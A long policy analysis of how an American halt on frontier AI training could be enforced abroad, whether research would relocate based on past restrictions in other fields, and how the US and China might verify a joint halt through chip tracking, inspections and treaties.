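Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a customer's question releases any technology, because the customer never sees the model's parameters or source code. BIS's earlier view that export rules did not cover cloud computing supports this. Commerce could reply that distillation lets a rival extract a model's abilities from its answers. The article finds this unconvincing because the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though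 a determined engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code.

Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. He thinks some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, could themselves count as controlled technology. But he finds it far from clear that all remote use is an export, and notes that the House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted it.

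Congress could avoid most of this dispute by writing a halt into law, because a statute could ban training a model without treating it as an export. The difficulty would be deciding how far the ban should reach beyond American borders.

### What American law could follow abroad

#### Chips

American law is strongest on chips. Export rules cover both the original sale and re-exports, which are shipments from one foreign country to another. They also cover many advanced chips made abroad with American technology. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November rule kept that provision's worldwide reach.

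But the rules are designed to keep chips from China, and they would barely slow an American company that wanted to train models in a friendly country. Before November, exporters needed licences to supply about 40 countries, as well as companies headquartered in China wherever they operated, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Britain, Canada and Japan are not on the list. Singapore and Malaysia are now on it, but with the exemption for American companies. The United Arab Emirates is on it too, with an exception for deals that involve only preapproved organisations, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

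A halt would need a different test, based on what the chips are for. The government could require a licence to export chips to any data centre that would train models above the threshold, whoever owned it. The November rule's limit on rented computing power is a starting point. The broader export ban in the Sanders data-centre bill would be simpler to enforce, but it would also hurt allies that had no frontier developers.

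These controls would work best on future shipments. If a foreign data centre already had its chips and ignored an American order, the United States could block further shipments but could not switch off the chips already there. The threat of losing supply would matter to a company that needed new chips every year, but very little to a Chinese laboratory that used Huawei's.

#### Models

Export controls are weaker for model parameters than for chips. The Biden administration added the parameters of some advanced models to the export control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce the control. The November 2026 rule, which tightened controls on chips, formally removed the parameters from the list.

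An American company can now generally send a model to its own data centre in London without a licence, unless the government stops it with a letter like the one Anthropic received. The legal case for controlling this transfer would be stronger than it was for chatbot answers, because both Harvard Law Review and Rozenshtein regard a model's parameters as the technology itself. A halt would have to restore the licence requirement and apply it to transfers within a company. It could do nothing about open-weight models, which people anywhere may already have downloaded.

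#### People

Another set of rules restricts what "US persons" may do, even when they are abroad and handle no American goods. The term includes citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum. The BIS restrictions cover helping to make advanced chips in China or to supply certain chipmaking machines. When the government introduced these limits, ArentFox Schiff, in *US Drops New Export Controls*, expected them to make it very difficult, if not impossible, for Americans to do engineering work for Chinese chip and supercomputer companies.

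Training an ordinary commercial AI model is not among the restricted activities. An American could therefore take a job training one in Toronto or London, and probably in Beijing if the work involved no controlled technology. Congress could add frontier training to the list and bar Americans, and the foreign companies they control, from doing it anywhere.

Such a ban would still have gaps. It would no longer bind a Canadian or Chinese citizen who had worked in California on a temporary visa and then gone home. To prosecute an American who stayed abroad, the government would normally need the host country to extradite them, and most countries do that only for acts that are also crimes under their own law. Export rules and trade-secret law can protect a company's files and particular methods, but researchers who leave would keep their general skill and experience.

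### Would they go to an ally or a rival?

Each of the likely destinations lacks something that American laboratories have.

| Destination | Main attraction | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| China | Home to many leading researchers, with several developers near the frontier | Few chips and much lower pay |
| Gulf states | Money, energy and large planned campuses | Few local researchers and dependence on American chips |
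| Britain | Google DeepMind and many experienced researchers | Expensive electricity |
| Canada | Strong universities, hydroelectric power and a short move | Less capital |
| European Union | A large market and many researchers | Expensive electricity and stricter AI rules |
| Japan | Capital and advanced industry | Few frontier researchers |
| Singapore | An established base for foreign companies | Little land or power for data centres |

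Moving AI research to Britain or Japan would weaken the halt but would not give an authoritarian state the lead. The host government could also join the halt, and the United States would have considerable influence over that government as long as the country's data centres relied on American chips. But the United States would have no say in how American researchers who moved to China used what they knew.

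The Gulf states are American partners but also authoritarian monarchies, so a company that moved there to escape a halt would put powerful computers within reach of a government that American voters might trust no more than China's. Washington would have some control because it could threaten to withhold new chips, but that control would weaken once a Gulf government had enough of them, since the chips would keep working for years.

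Past moves suggest that some researchers would go to China rather than to an allied country. Of the 13 researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who left American institutions, ten went to Chinese ones. All 13 had first degrees from Chinese universities, so Canadians or Indians would probably choose differently, but the researchers most useful to China are also the most likely to have family there.

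A halt that only allies join could make China more attractive to researchers who want to continue frontier work. If Britain and Canada still allowed that work, a Chinese researcher in California could move to London or Toronto for better pay and more chips than Beijing could offer. If they joined the halt, China would be one of the few countries left where that researcher could continue. The allies would then have to give such researchers a reason to stay, for example by paying them well to work on AI safety and guaranteeing their right to remain.

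## Did research move when other fields were restricted?

Restrictions in other fields have pushed some work abroad, but seldom most of it, and few scientists seem to have emigrated. American stem-cell researchers lost ground for several years after the government limited their funding in 2001, then largely recovered with help from private donors and foreign partners. When China banned bitcoin mining in 2021, computing moved abroad within months, although many miners stayed and kept mining in secret. The amount of work that moves seems to depend mainly on whether people can legally continue at home and how easily they can move what they need.

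### Stem-cell research after 2001

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body. Researchers first isolated human ones in 1998, but obtaining them normally meant destroying an embryo. On 9 August 2001, President Bush limited federal funding to research on cell lines (stocks of cells grown from a single embryo) that already existed. Scientists could still work on new lines with private or state money, as long as they kept that work physically separate from their federally funded work.

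Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how much the policy harmed American science. They separately counted the American and foreign papers that cited 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells. They did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. Both fields took off in 1998 after American discoveries, but the government put no special limits on RNA interference. If Americans lost ground to foreigners only in stem cells, the policy was the likely cause.

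By this measure, American stem-cell research was 51% below the expected level in 2001, 59% below it in 2002 and 2003, and 29% below it from 2004 to 2007. The gap was widest in 2003, and by 2007 it was too small to tell apart from chance.

Bush announced the policy in August 2001, and a project takes six months to a year to produce a paper, so his announcement can explain little of that year's fall. Furman and colleagues point to the uncertainty that began with the 2000 election. If they are right, a long debate in Congress about an AI halt could lead companies to cancel or move projects before any law passed.

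Rich universities recovered first. The top 25 had almost caught up soon after 2003, while other American institutions never fully did. Harvard, for example, opened a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had received about $50 million from donors by 2006. American researchers also worked with foreign colleagues who had easier access to new cell lines. Papers by these international teams fell in 2001 but not afterwards. State governments helped later, but their first grants for research projects came in December 2005, after the recovery had begun.

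Some researchers probably changed subjects instead of countries. When Furman and colleagues compared research on human embryonic stem cells with research on adult and animal stem cells, they found a clear American shortfall only in 2002 and 2003. They think scientists had switched from embryonic cells to adult and animal cells, which made research on those cells a poor comparison. An AI researcher whose large training run became illegal could similarly switch to smaller models.

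#### A more optimistic count

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) concluded in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* that the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American research. They compared each country's share of 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells with its share of papers in two neighbouring fields. A paper with authors in several countries counted for each of them.

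| Authors' country | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| All 34 countries with permissive rules | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| – Britain | 8% | 6% | 6% |
| – China | 6% | 11% | 13% |
| – South Korea | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| – Israel | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| – Singapore | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| All 10 countries with strict rules | 11% | 28% | 25% |

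The two studies can be reconciled. Only 42 of the 1,847 papers appeared in the first five years after the 1998 discovery, so a shortfall from 2001 to 2003 hardly affects a total that runs to 2010. A country can fall behind for a few years in a young field and still end the decade with its usual share. This is less reassuring for AI, because a setback of two or three years would be several times as long as the American lead.

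The countries with strict rules did much worse than the United States, and their share of the research was less than half their share of neighbouring fields. Most of them banned the research rather than just refusing to fund it. A national halt on frontier training would also be a ban, so Germany and Japan, both in this group, may be a better guide to its effects than the United States. But public disapproval may have discouraged scientists there as much as the law did.

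Although China's rules were permissive, its share of papers on human embryonic stem cells was only about half its share in the other two fields, while Israel, Singapore and South Korea did far better than usual. These figures show where people did the work, but they don't show whether anyone moved to do it. Some foreign scientists entered the field because they saw an opportunity. According to Vakili and colleagues, scientists and others in China, India and Brazil told an interviewer that American reluctance gave them a real chance to make a difference.

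The US share of work on creating new cell lines, the narrow area that the policy targeted, did decline after 2001 (Moon and Cho, 2014, *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*). This work was less than a tenth of the field, so the decline barely affected the overall US share. A halt on AI research would target the most important part of its field, where a loss would matter much more.

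#### Did the scientists leave?

One prominent stem cell scientist, Roger Pedersen, left the University of California at San Francisco for Britain in 2001. Levine (2006) notes in *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* that Pedersen decided to go before Bush announced his stem cell policy, partly because political uncertainty threatened his work.

Levine also surveyed American scientists about job offers. Heads of stem-cell laboratories were 5.3 times as likely as heads of laboratories in less controversial fields to have had an offer from abroad in the past year, according to California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006). But the survey found too few foreign offers to support firm conclusions (BioEdge, *ARE STEM CELL SCIENTISTS MIGRATING?*). Many people who receive an offer also stay where they are.

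The addresses that scientists give on their papers are better evidence of actual moves. They show a small rise in 2003 in moves abroad by American researchers on human embryonic stem cells, but the rise could be due to chance and it soon reversed. California was a stronger draw than other countries. In November 2004 its voters approved $3 billion for stem-cell research. Among researchers outside California who changed city, the share moving there rose from 5% in 2003 to 12% in 2006.

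California could help because federal law left the research legal. It could not do the same during a national ban on frontier training, because a state cannot legalize what federal law prohibits. AI researchers who wanted to continue that work would have to leave the country, but stem cell scientists' past preferences suggest that most would not choose China. *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* found that scientists preferred countries with permissive rules, but that China appealed mainly to American-based scientists of Chinese origin.

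### China's ban on bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners run specialised chips that make enormous numbers of guesses, and whoever guesses correctly first earns new bitcoins. Mining is the nearest precedent for moving AI computing across borders, because it also depends on expensive chips and cheap electricity. China still had the largest share of the world's mining when its government banned it in June 2021.

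Cambridge University's Centre for Alternative Finance uses internet addresses to estimate where miners work. The table shows each country's share of the world's mining power.

| Date | China | United States | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| April 2021 | 46% | 16.8% | 8.2% |
| August 2021 | About 0% | 35.4% | 18.1% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 37.8% | 13.2% |

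The first two rows come from *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021). China had already lost a large part of its share of mining before the ban, so the ban cannot explain the whole shift. At the time, the data covered only about 37% of the world's mining power.

In June 2021 the world's total Bitcoin mining power fell by 38%, roughly China's share just before its ban on mining (Rauchs 2021, *Geographic shift*). By late December the total had almost returned to its old level. American mining power grew from 26 quintillion guesses a second in June to 43 quintillion in August and 71 quintillion in January 2022. Part of that growth probably came from new machines, so it overstates how much equipment left China.

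China's share of Bitcoin mining seemed to jump from nothing to 22% in September. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) finds this implausible, because miners would have needed time to find or build that many hidden sites. Many miners probably never stopped, but hid their location at first by sending their traffic through foreign servers, then became less careful over time. Since the world total had almost recovered by January, Chinese mining was probably about half as large as before the ban.

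Covert miners, who use small, scattered sites and off-grid electricity, have been hard to eliminate even for a government with China's surveillance powers. In early 2026 China still had about 12% of the world's Bitcoin mining power, according to figures from the company Hashrate Index in Bitcoinist's *Bitcoin Hash Still Concentrated As Top 3 Nations Control 65%* (2026).

A frontier AI training cluster would be slower to move and harder to hide than mining machines, because its chips have to work together. A mining machine works alone, so its owner can put it anywhere with power and an internet connection. The speed at which miners left after the ban is therefore closer to an upper limit on how fast AI hardware could leave a country than to a forecast.

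The places that received the miners had limits too. Kazakhstan ran short of electricity within months, and its government raised taxes on miners and pursued unregistered ones. Mining power fell there but kept growing in the United States, which had more spare capacity.

### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared they might accidentally create a new disease. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten other American scientists published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off the experiments they considered most dangerous, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics.

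The moratorium was voluntary, but researchers apparently kept to it, including those in other countries. It lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the danger. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this idea into detailed guidelines that required more secure laboratories for riskier experiments and prohibited a few. The NIH relaxed the guidelines over the next few years as the danger came to look smaller.

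Little research seems to have moved abroad, but one well-known experiment did. In 1978 several teams were competing to make human insulin in bacteria. The guidelines required a very secure laboratory for work with human genes, so Walter Gilbert's group from Harvard took its experiment to Porton Down, the British centre for research on biological weapons and defences against them. The attempt failed because rat DNA had contaminated the samples. Genentech, a small Californian company, succeeded first, working in the US. It built the gene from chemicals instead of taking it from human cells, and the strictest rules didn't apply to synthetic DNA.

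Gilbert's team went to Britain for a few weeks to use a suitable building, not to escape regulation for good. An AI company could similarly rent a foreign data centre for a single training run. Genentech instead stayed and succeeded with a method that the rules allowed. A compute threshold would reward AI developers for doing the same.

The 1974 moratorium was short, and scientists had proposed it themselves. Few of them had commercial reasons to break it. Frontier AI developers are competing for large revenues, and many oppose a halt, so they would be less likely to comply voluntarily.

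### Genetically modified crops in Europe

European governments allowed research on genetically modified (GM) crops but made the resulting crops very difficult to sell. The European Union approved no new GM crops for planting between 1998 and 2010, and protesters often destroyed field trials. In 2004 the Swiss company Syngenta said it would move its GM crop research from Britain to North Carolina.

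In January 2012, the German chemical company BASF announced that it would move the headquarters of its plant-science business from Limburgerhof, Germany, to Raleigh, North Carolina. It blamed a lack of acceptance of GM crops among European consumers, farmers and politicians. The company stopped developing GM crops meant only for Europe and planned to cut about 140 European jobs, some of which would move to Raleigh. It kept research sites in Berlin and in Ghent, Belgium.

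Companies also had reasons besides regulation to leave. Farmers in North and South America already grew GM crops on a huge scale, and BASF was developing new ones with the American company Monsanto. BASF would have had good reason to expand in the United States even if European rules had been looser. Still, these moves lasted, and they took place over more than a decade of restrictions, which gave companies time to conclude that Europe would not loosen its rules.

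The country that imposed the halt would be the largest market for AI. An American AI company that left would be moving away from many of its customers, unlike BASF, which moved towards its own. If the halt also banned the sale of new models in the United States, companies would have less reason to stay close to American customers and more reason to look for buyers abroad.

### Gain-of-function research on viruses

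Some scientists alter viruses to learn which changes would make them more dangerous, work often called gain-of-function research. In October 2014 the American government stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease in mammals. This halted 21 projects, although the NIH later let ten continue. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review for such work.

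The argument about displacement mostly concerns the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. The American organisation EcoHealth Alliance passed NIH money to the institute for research on bat coronaviruses. During the pause, scientists in Wuhan combined parts of different bat viruses and published the results. The NIH had decided these experiments fell outside the pause. It acknowledged in 2021 that mice infected with one of the altered viruses had become sicker than mice infected with the original.

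These facts are established, but people still disagree about whether the work was gain-of-function research, because they define the term differently. Critics say that the United States paid for experiments in China that it had stopped at home. NIH officials answered that the experiments did not meet the policy's definition. People also disagree about whether such research had anything to do with the origin of Covid-19.

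The evidence that the pause itself moved work to Wuhan is weak. The grant began a few months before the pause, and the American and Chinese researchers had worked together for years. The pause affected only 21 projects, so a shift would also be hard to detect by counting papers, the method economists used for stem cells. The case shows how a restriction can fail without anyone moving. If a halt allowed American companies to pay for frontier training by foreign partners, the companies could continue the work through people who already lived abroad.

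### Do strict environmental rules drive industry abroad?

Economists have studied relocation most thoroughly in polluting industries. The pollution-haven hypothesis is that factories move to countries with weak environmental rules. This is hard to test because a country with a lot of heavy industry may adopt strict rules in response to the pollution. A simple comparison could then make it look as if strict rules attract factories.

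Better studies follow industries or companies as the rules change. Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor studied American trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986. Net imports grew most in the industries where pollution-control costs had risen most. For the average industry, however, higher regulatory costs explained a change in net imports equal to only about a tenth of the growth in trade.

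Rema Hanna compared American multinationals that were more and less exposed to tougher air-pollution rules. The rules led the affected companies to increase foreign assets by about 5% and foreign output by about 9%. The companies did not favour poor countries, where one might expect the weakest rules. Reviews of the evidence have also found that the effects are real but small compared with other influences on where companies produce.

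An AI halt could cause much more relocation than environmental rules do. Environmental rules usually raise costs by a few per cent, and a factory that pays them can keep operating. A halt would leave a company no legal way to train a frontier model at home. Many polluting factories are also harder to move than an AI model, because they depend on heavy equipment, nearby raw materials or local customers.

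### When does work move?

The cases suggest several conditions that make relocation more likely. Frontier AI meets some of them clearly and others only in part.

| Condition | Evidence | Would it apply to frontier AI? |
|---|---|---|
| The law bans the work instead of withdrawing public money | Countries with strict stem-cell laws did worse than the United States | Yes, under a national halt |
| No legal substitute exists at home | Genentech stayed by using synthetic DNA | Only in part, because research below a compute threshold could continue |
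| The restriction lasts for years | GM crop companies moved after long restrictions, but little moved in 1974 | Only if the halt is long or open-ended |
| Equipment is easy to move | Bitcoin mining shifted within months | Yes for models, much less for large clusters |
| The best customers are elsewhere | BASF moved towards farmers who could buy its seeds | Mostly no, unless the halt also bans sales |
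| Other countries have room for the work | Kazakhstan ran short of power, while the United States kept growing | Only in part, because few countries have enough spare chips |

Whether research moved abroad would probably depend most on how long the halt lasted. During a six-month halt, companies might rent some computing power abroad, much as Gilbert's group borrowed a laboratory, but they would have little reason to leave for good. After several years, investors would no longer be willing to wait, and a company that stayed might have little frontier work left to protect.

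The length of a halt would matter more under an outright ban than it did for stem cells. American institutions such as Harvard could ask donors to replace federal money, which helped them recover from the stem-cell policy. Frontier AI developers already use private money, and more of it would not make their work legal during a halt.

Foreign competitors can also grow without receiving any American researchers or chips. Israel and Singapore built up stem-cell research partly with their own scientists, and some Chinese researchers saw American reluctance as an opportunity. Counting departures would miss this kind of loss, so a government that wanted to know whether its halt was driving AI research abroad would have to compare how fast foreign laboratories grew before and after the halt began.

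## Could the two countries stop together and check each other?

The United States and China could probably verify a joint halt on the largest training runs, using methods that exist or are close to working, if both let inspectors into their data centres. Smaller runs would be much harder to police. By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed in writing to hold talks about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. They had not agreed to limit development.

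### What a joint halt would have to settle

A joint halt would remove the main reason to fear stopping. China could not overtake the United States if it had stopped too, and American researchers could not legally continue frontier work in Beijing. The United States would keep its lead, since both countries would resume from roughly where they stopped, so Chinese leaders might want something in return for staying behind, such as more access to chips.

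The two governments would first have to define what stops. The simplest rule is a limit on the number of operations used in training, like the 10²⁵ in the Casar and Sanders bill. But developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which from outside looks much like serving customers, because the model produces answers in both cases. A treaty that covered only pre-training would miss much of what makes new models better. Some researchers also want to restrict the search for better training methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how to verify such limits and acknowledges that evaders could use the research as a guide.

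#### Catching a cheat in time

Inspectors have to discover cheating before the cheater gains an advantage. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a verified pause between a leader and a follower six months behind. In the model, the follower gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's work, so it would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. That gives the leader time to notice a secret project and restart its own research.

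But both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and their compute doubles every six months. After two years, a cheating follower would need less than six months to catch up. Inspectors would have to work faster, which costs more. Eventually the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth to one of the countries. The table shows when this happens in Gan's examples.

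| Terms of the pause | How long both countries would keep to it |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 months |
| Both also carry out verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | They would not start |

The AI Futures Project has proposed a treaty called Plan A, with a five-year pause from 2035 to 2040, almost twice the longest period in the table. The exact number of months in the table means little, because Gan assumes the payoffs and takes several other figures from the AI Futures Project's guesses. Gan is more convincing on the general point that growth in compute makes cheating quicker, so a pause would last longer if it also limited new chips.

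Gan also finds that a follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it from breaking the halt would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. American chip controls would therefore make a joint halt easier to enforce, but they also give Beijing less reason to trust an American offer.

#### Responding to a cheat

The simplest response to cheating is to start training again. If a restart took three months, the leader in Gan's main example would initially have nine months to discover the cheating and decide what to do. After two years, it would have less than three months. Evidence of cheating may be ambiguous, and a government that restarted at the first suspicious sign could end the halt over a mistake. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for AI agreements, six of which include challenge inspections,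 in which inspectors visit a suspicious site at short notice. Such a visit could settle some doubts before either side restarted.

#### Other countries

The United States and China could not run a halt by themselves. To track chips, they would need help from the Netherlands, where ASML is based; Taiwan, whose company TSMC makes most advanced chips; and South Korea, home to two of the three main suppliers of fast memory.

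Countries with large data centres, such as the United Arab Emirates, would have to accept inspections or lose their supply of new chips. Countries without frontier developers would give up little, but they would want assurances that they could still buy chips for hospitals and businesses. As training became cheaper, more countries could break the rules, so the agreement would have to include them.

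### How the checks would work

#### Counting chips

Every other check is easier if governments know how many advanced chips exist and where they are. Few companies can make these chips, so inspectors could follow each new one from the factory to a monitored data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten, who work for the Existential Risk Observatory, think this is technically feasible today. As a last resort, governments could stop production at any factory whose chips they could not track. If they tracked every new chip, they would have to search for hidden older ones only once, at the start of the agreement.

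No government has such a register. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but knowing who owns a chip doesn't establish where it is. It attributes another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. The remaining 3.4 million belong to small companies and unknown owners. Even a count that missed only 1% of the world's chips would leave about 200,000 unaccounted for.

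Chips would be hardest to count in China. The owners of smuggled chips have good reason not to declare them. Inspectors would also need access to the Chinese factories that make Huawei's chips, but only three of the eight proposals mention factory inspections. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out gaming cards, although Chinese companies have bought large numbers of them for AI.

If training needed less computing power, each missing chip would be more useful for a banned training run. Simpler chips could also become good enough for such a run, and a country might be able to build a secret factory to make them. That factory would still be larger and easier to find than the data centre that used its chips.

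The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that the US Congress is considering closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad as part of a defence bill that must pass before the end of 2026. This would help count future exports but not chips that smugglers have already delivered.

#### Finding large data centres

Large data centres are hard to hide because they use a lot of electricity and their extensive cooling equipment shows up in satellite images. Epoch AI has used such images, building permits and company documents to locate sites that hold about 15% of the world's frontier AI chips. It looked only for large sites and used only public information, so intelligence agencies could presumably find many more.

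Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The table shows what sites of different sizes could do, with times calculated by assuming that each chip performs about 400 trillion useful operations a second.

| H100 chips | Power | Time for 10²⁵ operations | Time for 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
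| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 3 days | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 1 month | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 10 months | 79 years |

A site at the edge of what satellites can detect could exceed the Casar and Sanders limit in a month. But it would need eight years to complete a training run a hundred times larger, which is probably closer to what a new frontier model requires. Satellite images are therefore much more useful for preventing the training of new frontier models than for enforcing a low limit. If training became ten times more efficient, the larger run would take about ten months.

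Electricity records can help find data centres that can't be identified from pictures, because a warehouse that uses as much power as a small town is worth inspecting. They are less useful when a data centre has its own generators or shares a site with a steelworks. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as training gets cheaper, the search for hidden sites will be the first part of enforcement to fail.

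#### Inspecting the work

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are being used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) divides this task in two. Inspectors first check that the declared work is what the owner claims, and then that it accounts for all the computing at the site. Without the second check, a company could report honestly on half its chips and secretly train a model on the rest.

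One method is recomputation. The chips' owner records each job they run and its results, and inspectors rerun a random sample on computers they trust. If the results do not match, the owner's account is wrong. Network taps, which copy traffic, can provide an independent record, and power meters can show whether the chips did more work than the owner declared.

Engineers are testing these tools on a small scale. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, Amodo describes its pilot, which combines recomputation with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, lets a government-funded team try to defeat its checks and publish the results, including failures. Both companies want their tools adopted, so the independent attacks are more informative than the companies' own claims. A rack usually holds a few dozen chips, while a frontier training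 run uses tens of thousands. Neither company has shown that its system works at that scale.

A government that controls its own data centres would be harder to check than a private company. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that such a government could disguise training as inference, the ordinary running of a finished model. The growth of reinforcement learning makes this easier. Several of the proposed verification methods also assume that developers will keep building today's kind of language model, mainly through pre-training.

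Inspections also reveal secrets. Gan's model includes the cost of inspectors and equipment but not what a country loses when a rival looks inside its best laboratories. Amodo suggests checking a few narrow claims, such as whether a site is only running finished models, while keeping model parameters and customer data hidden. This might satisfy companies, but a military would probably still refuse to let inspectors into its data centres.

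A complete shutdown is easier to verify than a partial one, because inspectors can confirm that a building has no power without learning anything about the models run there. If inspectors cannot tell whether chips are doing banned work, they can have the owner turn the chips off. The country would then lose medical research and commercial services that used the same chips, so neither government would want to rely on shutdowns for long.

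#### Devices on chips

Chips could do some of the monitoring. Their built-in security features might keep a tamper-resistant log of the computations they run. Other proposals would make a chip report its location, stop working unless its licence was renewed, or shut down on command.

Another idea is to slow the connections between chips. A large pre-training run needs chips to exchange data constantly, while inference usually needs less communication. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes limits on these connections as promising, because they are harder to cheat than most simple measurements and engineers could probably introduce them with existing technology. But training methods that need less communication would get around the limits, and strict limits would slow some legitimate work.

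On-chip controls would not cover the millions of older chips that lack them, and a country that makes its own chips could leave a way around the controls. China also distrusts American chips. In July 2025 its regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20 chip, which the company denied existed. China is unlikely to accept an American shutdown switch unless its own engineers can examine it and Americans accept a similar switch on their chips.

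Sensors outside the chips avoid part of this problem, because both countries could build and inspect them together. They would also work with older chips and with Huawei's. But somebody would have to install them in every large data centre before the halt began, and guard them.

#### Whistle-blowers and spies

People can reveal secret AI work that monitoring equipment doesn't detect. An engineer might report a secret training run, and an intelligence agency might notice that dozens of well-known researchers had moved to the same town. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, five would protect whistle-blowers and two would have governments track where AI researchers work.

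American employees have criticised their companies in public, but a Chinese engineer who exposed a state project would take a far greater risk. Western governments waited almost 18 years for an inside account of the expanded Soviet germ-weapons programme. Smaller projects also have fewer people who could talk. Human sources are a useful addition to inspections, but a halt that depended on them would leave the United States better monitored than China.

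#### Training spread over many sites

A developer could avoid using one conspicuous data centre by splitting a training run across several small ones. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two versions of this. In distributed training, one developer links several clusters. In decentralised training, many people contribute computers, so there may be no single owner to inspect and no central point from which to shut the run down.

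*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents. The largest models probably have at least a hundred times as many. A developer could also split a training run among several cloud companies to keep each part below the reporting limit.

Mueller, a critic discussed in the same review, argues that controlling AI compute would require controlling all distributed computing, which he considers unrealistic at best. According to the review, governments could lose the ability to detect frontier training within a decade if these methods keep improving.

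Mueller's objection is strongest against rules for small runs. A frontier run still needs an enormous number of advanced chips. Splitting it across several sites makes the buildings harder to spot but doesn't reduce the number of chips, so inspectors with a good register could still tell that many were missing. Kryś and colleagues also think export controls would remain useful. If inspectors will depend on a register in ten years, governments have reason to start one now, while most frontier chips are still in large data centres.

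### Competing designs

#### A ban by treaty

The most complete design is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is an American organisation that expects superintelligence to be catastrophic if anyone builds it soon. The agreement would ban large-scale training. It is the only one of the eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* that would move chips into a limited number of monitored facilities.

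Under the draft treaty, inspectors would watch chip use at declared sites continuously. MIRI compares this to the International Atomic Energy Agency's round-the-clock surveillance of nuclear sites, and to American slaughterhouses, which cannot operate without a government inspector present. The treaty would also limit the connections between chips and the precision of their arithmetic to separate permitted work from banned training. A technical body would develop better methods as AI changed. Members would cap chip production and restrict the sale of chips and cloud services to countries outside the treaty.

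The draft treaty deals with most of the gaps in weaker plans, which is why it also requires the most from governments. Both countries would have to open nearly all their AI computing to foreign inspectors, at a time when they cannot agree on much smaller steps. For now, the treaty is more useful as a list of what a strict halt would involve than as a forecast of what the two countries might sign.

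#### Build the tools first

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of frontier AI companies, is much more modest. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for pacing automated AI research. It says these tools don't exist yet, and it doesn't ask anyone to slow down now. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Another signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, also wants companies to start designing the tools before the government gets involved.

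People who disagree about a halt can all support this, which helps explain the long list of names. It would also save time, since a government that decided to stop in 2028 would not first have to develop tools such as power meters. But companies can keep racing while the tools are under development and then call for more work on them. The statement sets no deadline and no level of danger at which anyone would use the tools.

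#### Amodei's global step

Amodei's plan puts coordination with authoritarian governments last, although he doesn't insist on the order. He considers outside evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pacing, and compares them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic has since begun working with outside evaluators. But evaluators inside Anthropic can't tell the US government anything about DeepSeek, and their reports would reassure the Chinese government only if it trusted them.

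In his November essay, Amodei wrote that the United States should pursue safety coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls", but he did not propose treaty terms. The Business Times reports that he wants the American government to have the power to halt work on a model that is too powerful to contain, but he rejects a general pause. His plan does not specify whether its global step would mean shared safety tests and a hotline, or real limits on both countries.

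#### A halt that waits for the other side

A conditional halt would be an American law that took effect only when China adopted similar limits. The United States would lose nothing if China refused, and Congress could pass it without waiting for a treaty. The American test-ban law of 1992 had a related condition.

This design suits the assurance game, in which each country would rather stop if the other does. It works less well if China would prefer to race alone, because Beijing could announce a halt, wait for the American one to begin and continue its research in secret. The law would therefore have to require inspections before the halt took effect and provide a way to lift it quickly if inspectors found cheating.

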